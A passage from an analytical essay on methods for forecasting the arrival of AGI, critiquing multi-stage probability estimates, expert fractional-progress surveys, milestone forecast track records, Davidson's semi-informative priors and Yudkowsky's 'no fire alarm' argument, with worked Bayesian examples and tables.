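Some published forecasts use the parallel schedule. A review by Epoch AI describes one for whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a human brain. The forecast separately estimates when there will be enough computing power, money and neuroscience, and when brain scans will be good enough, then takes the latest of the four dates. The median is 2064. The forecast treats the four dates as independent, but better scans would probably also speed up neuroscience, which would make 2064 too late.

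### Multiplying too many stages

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is correct if every stage is necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded. With many stages, the result is usually tiny. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiplied ten probabilities to estimate the chance that by 2043 AI could do nearly all human work at human cost or less.

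| Requirement | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | 60% |
| Learning tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Far greater production of chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment, such as by regulation, war, a pandemic or a depression (five probabilities combined) | 38% |
| **All of these** | **0.4%** |

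Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called the estimate unnecessarily conjunctive, meaning that it requires every stage to succeed when a surplus in one could make up for a shortfall in another. For example, better algorithms need fewer chips, and a more capable AI can manage with clumsier robots. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by calculating the chance that all five are above their own averages, which gives 3% when the true chance is 50%.

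Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had allowed for connections between the stages. Their 46% for chips and power assumed success at the earlier stages, and would otherwise have been much lower. But Christiano's objection doesn't depend on such connections. The five quantities in his example are independent, and each has a 50% chance of being above average. Multiplying gives the correct chance that all five are above average, 3%, but the question was about their sum.

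Another commenter noticed that the estimate included events that could delay AGI but none that could hasten it, such as an international race. Adding three such events, each with a 5% chance of putting AGI back on schedule, raises the result from 0.4% to over 14%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that including them would be reasonable. But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that this correction is also easy to overdo. Adding twenty such events instead of three would raise the result to 64%.

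Small errors also compound over ten stages. The ten probabilities have a geometric mean of 58%. If it were 79%, their product would be 10% instead of 0.4%, and few people can tell a 58% chance from a 79% chance when the event is decades away.

Both sides agreed that Christiano's biggest disagreement with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders was over how quickly AI would improve itself. METR's 2026 finding that AI caused most of the speedup at Anthropic supports Christiano on this point. The finding is weaker evidence about physical work, because faster software research does not by itself produce robots or chip factories.

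### Leaving stages out

A forecast based on an incomplete list of subproblems predicts AGI too early. The list can include only problems that people have noticed, and Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that they notice more as they make progress. Its example is self-driving cars, which advanced quickly and then turned out to be much further from completion than people had expected.

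The effect of omitting problems depends on the schedule. If the list of six problems should have had eight, the average time to solve them all rises from 60 to 80 years when researchers solve them in order, but only from 24.5 to 27.2 years when they work on them in parallel. If one advance solves every problem, the average doesn't change.

Now suppose that every two solutions reveal one new problem. Researchers who start with a list of six will have to solve eleven in all, because the first ten solutions reveal five new problems. After solving four, they would still have four left, while a forecaster who counted down from six would have expected two.

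A list can also include problems that nobody needs to solve. Coding agents became useful while continual learning was still unsolved, so a forecast that treated it as a prerequisite for automating programming would have been too late.

### Counting past insights

The Median Group, a research organization, tried to get around incomplete lists by counting past technical insights in AI. According to Epoch AI, the group's 2018 model included an insight if it was at least as significant as the LSTM, a network design for handling sequences such as text. The group fitted a straight line to the number of insights since 1945. A user guesses what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found, and the model extends the line until it reaches 100%.

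A simplified version shows how much the forecast depends on the guess. If insights have come at a steady pace since 1945, and by 2018 researchers had found a share *f* of those needed for AGI, the rest will take another 73 × (1 − *f*)/*f* years at that pace.

| Share found by 2018 | Year in which researchers find the last one |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2026 |
| 75% | 2042 |
| 50% | 2091 |
| 25% | 2237 |
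| 10% | 2675 |

Nobody knows whether the share is nearer 25% or 75%, and the dates those figures imply are almost 200 years apart. We can estimate the pace of discovery from the history of AI, but not the total number of discoveries needed.

Users who don't want to guess a single share can instead choose a Pareto distribution, which assumes that each doubling of the number of insights has the same chance of being enough. Epoch AI lists the model's results as a 4% chance of AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. A 14% chance per doubling roughly reproduces these figures. If the chance were 50%, the model would give about 30% by 2050 and a median of 2091.

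Epoch AI's staff gave this model only 3% of the total weight when they averaged five models. They pointed out that progress could be slower than the straight line if researchers found the easy insights first, or faster if growing investment speeds up discovery.

The model also leaves out gains from computing power, which now looks like a serious omission. If insights came at a steady pace, their number would have grown by only 11% from 2018 to 2026. In roughly that time, language models went from struggling to write a coherent paragraph to proving famous conjectures. A few of the new insights may have been unusually important, but growth in computing power surely explains much of the change.

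### Asking how far each subfield has come

In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), the economist Robin Hanson directly asked experts with twenty years' experience how much of the distance to human-level ability their subfield had covered in that time, and whether progress had sped up. They had to judge the subfield as people had defined it twenty years earlier, so that they wouldn't choose an area in hindsight because it had done well. Hanson, who was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, gave his own estimate for work on probability as 5% to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration.

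At a constant pace, a subfield that covers 5% of the distance in 20 years needs 400 years in total, so 380 remain. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, lists the answers up to 2017 in its *Hanson AI Expert Survey*. These are some of them, with the time left at a constant pace.

| Expert | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
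| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language | 20% | 80 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Natural language | 10% | 180 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | 0 |

Cardie and Kautz disagreed by a century about the same subfield. Kautz had also noticed faster progress in the previous five years, which the calculation doesn't include.

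In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question, without requiring twenty years' experience. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* compares the results. Hanson's survey implies a median of 372 years from 2020 until human-level AI, and the 2016 survey implies 36. Much of the gap comes from differences in the respondents' experience.

| Time in the subfield, 2016 survey | Responses | Median years left from 2020 |
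|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

Experience could have this effect even if everyone agreed about the history. Suppose a subfield covered 5% of the distance in fifteen years and another 15% in the next five. A researcher who was there throughout saw 20% in 20 years, and at that pace the remaining 80% would take 80 more years. One who arrived for the last five years saw 15%, and at that pace the rest would take about 27 years. Both report accurately what they saw, and the newcomer's estimate is better only if the faster pace continues.

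AI Impacts also assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. Under the parallel schedule, it would arrive when the slowest necessary subfield reaches that level. Based on the estimates from Hanson's experts, that would mean waiting thousands of years for robotic grasping, unless AGI doesn't need it.

A deeper problem with Hanson's method is that it assumes each further 5% of progress will take as long as the first. The computing power available to researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in the twenty years before he asked his question. If each further 5% took another twenty years of such growth, the remaining 95% would require 10^57 times as much computing power. Evolution produced human intelligence with vastly less. The later steps must therefore need less growth than the early ones, and the experts' percentages should rise faster and faster. If a subfield's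 percentage doubled every five years, it would go from 5% to 100% in 22 years rather than 380.

Later progress in language and reasoning was much closer to that example than to a straight line. OpenAI's o3 reached human level on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which require analogical reasoning, twelve years after Mitchell's estimate. GPT-5 earned full marks for reading and writing twelve years after Cardie's. Neither result shows that models match people at everything in these subfields, but both are clearly more than the additional 3% or 12% of the distance that a constant pace would have produced. The low estimates for robotics may prove more accurate.

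Even in Hanson's time, researchers didn't seem to believe what their percentages implied. Grace (2015) noted in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* that researchers asked directly for a date typically put human-level AI 30 or 40 years away.

### How the milestone forecasts have fared

Besides dates for human-level AI, the AI Impacts surveys collect forecasts for narrower milestones, and many of these forecasts are now old enough to check. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked 32 of the milestones about six and a half years after the survey. The experts' probabilities implied that about nine would have happened by then, and Levermore judged that ten had. Text generation and coding had progressed faster than the experts predicted, and game playing and robotics more slowly.

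Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting 1 for a milestone that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The experts scored 0.19, or 0.21 in Levermore's corrected version. If they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, they would have scored 0.26.

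That is less impressive than it sounds, because nine milestones out of 32 is 28%, and someone who gave every milestone a 28% chance would have scored about 0.22. The experts were right about the overall pace but showed little skill in predicting which milestones would come first, so a laboratory that used their forecasts to rank subproblems would have gained little. Levermore's method may understate their skill, because it rounded most probabilities down.

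Levermore's check stopped just before GPT-4. In a later survey, experts expected AI to take years to write a high-school history essay or to answer easily searchable questions better than an expert. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months. Professional forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They predicted a top score of 57.1%, and the best model reached 67.5%.

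More recent forecasts have also been too cautious. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that AI would score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026, the median expert in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours before the survey closed.

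Not every group has erred in this direction. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its survey for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected human-level AI fairly soon, so they may have been more willing than most to predict high scores.

Milestone forecasts also seem to have little influence on the date people give for human-level AI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey in which researchers expected an AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey. Over the same three years, the median date for human-level AI moved from 2058 to 2060. Among 49 people who answered both surveys, it moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for this change to be statistically significant. If writing a bestselling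 novel were a step toward human-level AI, expecting it 25 years sooner should have brought the date for human-level AI forward too, unless another step determined that date.

The wording of a question affects the forecast more than any milestone does. The 2023 survey gave a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the median was 69 years later when the question was about occupations instead of tasks.

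Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found inconsistencies even within the question about tasks. Researchers asked when the chance would reach 50% typically said in 20 years, but those asked for the chance within 20 years typically said 30%. Adamczewski recommends combining the answers on tasks and occupations and reporting a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. This range doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. A quarter of them put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

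### Khoja's forecast

Khoja's forecast from October 2025 comes more directly from a list. Khoja and Hiscott judged how hard each of GPT-5's gaps would be to close. Khoja then estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

These figures imply that AGI has about a 20% chance of arriving each year until the end of 2028 and, if it hasn't arrived by then, a 37% chance in each of the next two years. If AGI depended on a single breakthrough with the same 20% chance every year, the chance of reaching it by the end of 2030 would be only 68%. A rising yearly chance fits a list of problems that researchers work on in parallel, because in the early years at least one problem almost always remains unsolved.

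Lasting memory is worth ten points, so a model without it can't score above 90%. Khoja must therefore consider a breakthrough in memory by the end of 2028 at least 50% likely. The exact figure depends on the gaps in six other abilities that Khoja and Hiscott discussed. If each gap has an independent 90% chance of closing by then, all six close with a probability of 53%, and the chance of a memory breakthrough would have to be 94% for an overall chance of 50%. If general progress closes either all six or none, again with a 90% chance of closing them, 56% is enough. Abilities tend to improve together, so the lower figure is more realistic, though it is still a confident forecast for a problem that needs a breakthrough.

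By December 2026 the forecast had two years left, and continual learning was still unsolved. The result may also depend on whether the grader counts an agent's notes as memory.

Bouchard put the chance of AGI within a decade at much less than 0.01% but gave no schedule. A chance of exactly 0.01% would require each of Bouchard's six problems to take 14 years on average if researchers must solve them in order, or 41 years if they work on them in parallel and independently. If one advance could solve all six, the average wait for it would be 100,000 years. So anyone who shares Bouchard's confidence has to be nearly certain that no single advance in the next decade will solve the whole list.

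## Forecasting when no milestone is accepted

Bouchard's low probability for AGI rests partly on the claim that language models have made no progress on any of the six problems. Even if that were true, what it implies about the date would depend on whether the parts of an AGI usually arrive one at a time or all together.

### What a lack of solved components implies

Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to AGI arriving within ten years ("near") and arriving later or never ("far"), then learns that nobody has solved any component. Under Bayes' rule, the forecaster should multiply the odds of near to far by the chance of seeing no solved component if AGI is near, divided by the chance of seeing none if it is far.

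If researchers usually finish components one by one, a field within ten years of AGI should have finished some. The forecaster might put the chance of having finished none at 20% if AGI is near and 80% if it is far. The probability of "near" then falls from 50% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8), or 20%. Under cognitive synergy, however, components achieve little until nearly all of them work, so the forecaster would see little progress beforehand in either case. If the two chances are instead 90% and 95%, the probability of "near" falls only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.95), or 49%.

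| How components arrive | Probability of "near" if none is solved | Probability of "near" if at least one is solved |
|---|---|---|
| One by one | 20% | 80% |
| Together at the end | 49% | 67% |

Anyone who treats the lack of solved components as strong evidence for a distant date must therefore treat the first clear solution as strong evidence for an early one. A forecaster who considers both patterns equally likely arrives at 39% if no component is solved, and should also raise the probability that components arrive together from 50% to 65%, because a lack of solved components is more likely under that pattern.

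The criterion for a solution also matters. Theorem proving already meets four of the five criteria, so anyone who sees no solved component must be using a very strict criterion or a list that omits it. Theorem proving fails only the criterion that someone can explain how the method works. Such explanations would probably be missing whether AGI was near or far, so their absence is almost no evidence about when AGI will arrive.

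### Forecasting from effort and failure alone

A forecaster can also leave components out altogether. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who has been isolated since AI research began in 1956 and has heard only how much effort the field has made and that it has not yet built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

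He starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. If each year of AI research is a trial, the rule gives a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success in the next year after *n* failures. After 64 failures, the chance is 1 in 66 for the next year and 20% by 2036. But the rule also gives a 50% chance of success in the very first year and 91% in the first ten, and ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast.

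Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a smaller first-trial probability, 1/*m*. In the version he uses most, this starting belief has the same weight as *m* earlier trials with one success. After *n* real failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*m* + *n*). The chance of failing for *k* more years is then

(*m*+*n*−1)/(*m*+*n*) × (*m*+*n*)/(*m*+*n*+1) × … × (*m*+*n*+*k*−2)/(*m*+*n*+*k*−1)

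Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (*m*+*n*−1)/(*m*+*n*+*k*−1). The chance of success within *k* years is therefore *k*/(*m*+*n*+*k*−1). The table uses *n* = 70, because about 70 years have passed since 1956, and *k* = 10 for the decade ahead.

| First-trial probability | Chance in the first ten years of research | Chance in the next ten years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
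| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 16.9% | 7.8% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure to build AGI should greatly lower the forecast of someone who expected quick success, but hardly change the forecast of someone who always expected it to take centuries. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence that the chance of AGI is low. In his model, a forecast can be very low only if the forecaster believes AGI would have looked extremely hard even in 1956.

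To choose the first-trial probability, he looked at several kinds of project. Eleven ambitious technologies that scientific fields set out to build took a median of 75 years. All eleven succeeded, so he adjusted for the failures missing from the list and got a conservative estimate of 1/300. Inventions that transformed work and society as much as AGI might are so rare that they suggest a figure below 1/130. A notable open conjecture in mathematics has about a 1/170 chance of being solved each year. He also checked that the method would not predict an absurd number of breakthroughs when applied to other technologies that people were trying to build in 2020. He considered all these arguments fairly weak, and chose a central estimate of 1/300 and a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

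That estimate gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in total research effort, or in the computing power behind the largest AI system, as a trial. Both were growing quickly, so each year contained more trials, and the chance rose to 8% and 15% respectively. His overall estimate, which includes some chance that AGI is impossible, was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) expresses the same forecast as dates, with a 10% chance of AGI by about 2044 and a median after 2100.

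The method does not factor in how close existing systems are to AGI. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made its near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026 it probably made them too low, because the method leaves out proofs of famous conjectures and the rapid growth of time horizons.

### When was the first trial?

Critics object that a "first trial" with a definite chance of success is meaningless. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb however often they tried, because nobody knew enough about electricity or materials. On this view, the chance is practically zero until the prerequisites exist and then rises steeply, so the failures of the 1950s are no evidence about the chance of success in the 2020s. Defenders answer that invention often proceeds by trial and error. Thomas Edison tested thousands of plant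 materials for his filament, and any of them might have worked. But Edison's search was the last stage of a long development, after other inventors had made bulbs that glowed briefly.

Changing the starting date shows how much the objection matters. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 8.9% if the trials began in 1956. It is 12% if they began in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain became affordable. It is 0.2% if they began in 5000 BC, a date chosen on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work. Davidson reduces the effect by weighting years by technological progress, which was very slow in ancient times. This raises the 5000 BC figure to 5%.

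He also tested models in which AGI needs several independent parts, so that early success is nearly impossible. After a few decades, these models gave yearly chances of AGI within a factor of two of the simple model's. This agreement depends on not knowing how many parts researchers have finished, since the models allow that only one may remain.

Suppose, for example, that AGI needs two independent parts, each with a first-trial probability of 1/101. The chance of finishing both within the first hundred years is 25%, the same as for a single part with a first-trial probability of about 1/300. After 70 years without AGI, the chance of reaching it in the next ten depends on what the forecaster knows about the parts.

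| What the forecaster knows | Chance of AGI in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| Only that AGI does not exist | 3.4% |
| Researchers have solved one part | 5.6% |
| Researchers have solved neither part | 0.3% |

The lack of AGI was weak evidence, but here the lack of any solved part cuts the chance to less than a tenth. The large effect comes from assuming that the parts are independent. If one advance could provide both parts, most of the effect would disappear.

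### Extrapolating without an explanation

Bouchard distrusts forecasts of this kind and agrees with Deutsch that extending a trend without explaining its cause amounts to believing in magic. Extending trends can also produce opposite forecasts from the same history, since someone impressed by recent AI can expect AGI soon, while someone who sees hardly any progress on the six problems can expect to wait centuries. Bouchard rejects both forecasts, but thinks AGI is very unlikely in the next five to ten years because so much basic science is missing. Beyond that, Bouchard says nobody can tell whether AGI is 30, 60, 90 or 120 years away.

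Deutsch explains the underlying argument in *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Joe Walker. He distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody has discovered yet. Someone forecasting energy production in 1900 could not have included nuclear power, because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity. Even a forecaster who knew nuclear power was coming might have concluded that it would prevent global warming, because they could not have foreseen the movement against it. Scientists can calculate the chance that an asteroid from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth, but not the chance that one from elsewhere in the galaxy will. Deutsch rejects using base rates for catastrophes that lack a good explanation, and he would presumably reject Davidson's historical comparisons for the same reason.

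The argument that distant dates are unknowable also undermines Bouchard's confidence about the next decade. If AGI depends on discoveries that nobody can foresee, nobody can rule out an early discovery either. Suppose the chance of AGI is 0.01% in the next ten years, and the remaining probability is spread evenly over the following 110 because nobody can tell those years apart. Each later decade then has a chance of about 9%, and the forecaster would have to explain why the chance per decade rises about 900-fold after year ten.

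One possible explanation is that engineers need time to build and test a system even after a breakthrough, which makes AGI next month very unlikely. But development time accounts for a year or two, and hardly for ten.

In a November 2025 post, Bouchard offers another explanation, that current AI learns too inefficiently. AlphaStar needed over 2,500 times as much practice at StarCraft II as a professional player, and Bouchard argues that there is not enough electricity or data to make up for such a gap. This is the kind of explanation Deutsch asks for. If it is right, larger versions of current systems will not become AGI, but somebody could still invent a better method. Bouchard also wrote that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any field, and doubted that even a million times more data and computing power would change this. Within about a year, models had proved several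 famous conjectures.

In the shorter version of *Creative Blocks* published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), Deutsch wrote that AGI research had made no progress in six decades. He still did not conclude that AGI was far away, and thought a single idea might be enough.

Bouchard's first conclusion is therefore inconsistent with the argument for the second. That argument counts against confidence that AGI is near, but equally against a probability of 0.01%. Bouchard has conceded that all such guesses, including Bouchard's own, have very little value.

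People who have to make decisions can't avoid probabilities altogether, though. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on preparations that would save it $50 billion if AGI arrives within ten years. Spending the money makes sense only if the chance is above 2%. A government that refuses to estimate the chance still has to decide whether to spend the money.

### No fire alarm

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) that people waiting for a sign everyone accepts may not get one before AGI itself. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out questionnaires. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people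 hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

Yudkowsky expects the signs of AGI to always be open to dispute, like smoke that may or may not mean a fire. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Not knowing how to do something feels much the same whether the solution is two years away or fifty. Each breakthrough also leaves people unsure how many more they need.

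He adds that the first impressive tasks that AI masters will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. When the computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, researchers learned more about how easy chess was for a machine than about progress towards AGI. Such a success is almost as likely if AGI is far away as if it is near, so it should change a forecast only slightly.

Events since then mostly support him on the lack of agreement. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as achievements once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI achieved them all, and people still did not agree that AGI was near. They still disagreed in September 2026, when Huang declared that AGI had arrived. Deutsch would not accept a test result as proof, and argues in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having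 your own story* that nobody can test for AGI as they would test a piece of software.

But the lack of an alarm does not show that AGI is close. People remember Wright's and Fermi's doubts because the breakthroughs came so soon afterward. Other forecasters expected breakthroughs too early. Deutsch recalls in his essay that Alan Turing expected people to speak of thinking machines by 2000 without expecting to be contradicted, and that Arthur C. Clarke expected the same by 2001.

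Grace (2021) disputes the comparison because even fire alarms rarely work in the way Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. Grace thinks people usually come to recognize a danger through growing evidence, more discussion and a few individuals who risk embarrassment by speaking early. Fear of embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. A commenter on the essay, posted as *Beyond fire alarms*, replied that there is little evidence of people coordinating well before a danger arrives, citing the international response to COVID-19 as a counterexample.

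Grace's point matters more for forecasting, and the commenter's matters more for policy. A forecaster can learn from disputed evidence without waiting for others to agree. Suppose someone gives AGI within ten years a 10% chance, then sees ten disputed signs, each 1.5 times as likely to appear if AGI is that close as if it isn't. If the signs are independent, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the chance becomes 86%. If the signs overlap so much that they amount to only three independent ones, the chance becomes 27%. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, so forecasters can easily count the same evidence several times.

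Yudkowsky also expected uncertainty about when AGI will arrive to stay about the same until very near its arrival. By November 2026, some forecasters were openly predicting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Either opinion can shift earlier than he expected, or AGI is near.

### Making a forecast without an agreed milestone

A forecaster who cannot tell how many components are finished should widen the range of dates in both directions. Suppose the forecaster assumes an average wait of 20 years, with the same chance of success every year, and then realizes that the average could equally well be 5, 20 or 80 years.

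| Assumed average wait | 10% chance of AGI within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 2.1 years | 14 years | 46 years |
| 5, 20 or 80 years, equally likely | 1.3 years | 12 years | 98 years |

The median hardly changes, but the later limit of the forecast more than doubles and the earlier limit moves closer to the present. Moving the whole forecast later would be a mistake, because forecasters who don't know what is missing also don't know whether it is a lot.

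Forecasters should also say in advance which observations would change their estimate. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive achievement they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. One of them named a score of 80% to 90% on the Winograd schemas. The forecast was right, but a system passed 90% less than a year after the two years ended. Specific forecasts like this let others check a forecaster's judgment long before AGI arrives.

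For continual learning, a forecaster might ask whether any system will, by the end of 2027, learn an unfamiliar job over a month and keep the skill without access to its notes. Suppose the chance of this is 60% if AGI is near and 20% if it is far. Starting from even odds, a success would raise the probability that AGI is near to 75%, and a failure would lower it to about 33%. The overall chance of success is 40%, so the weighted average of the two updated estimates equals the original estimate (0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 33% ≈ 50%). Anyone who would raise the estimate after a success must therefore be willing to lower it after a failure.

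Finally, forecasters should report results for several lists of subproblems, because what an observation implies depends on the length of the list. Suppose each item independently has a 30% chance of being solved by now if AGI is near and a 5% chance if it is far. The table again starts from even odds.

| Observation | Probability of "near" with 6 items | Probability of "near" with 34 items |
|---|---|---|
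| No item solved | 14% | Under 0.01% |
| At least one item solved | 77% | 55% |

One solved item is weak evidence that AGI is near when the list is as long as Cremer and Whittlestone's, because somebody will probably have solved one even if AGI is far away. A forecaster using such a list should count how many items are solved. The first success would matter much more on a list as short as Bouchard's. Averaging the results from different lists into one probability would hide whether forecasters disagree about what AI has achieved or about which problems belong on the list.
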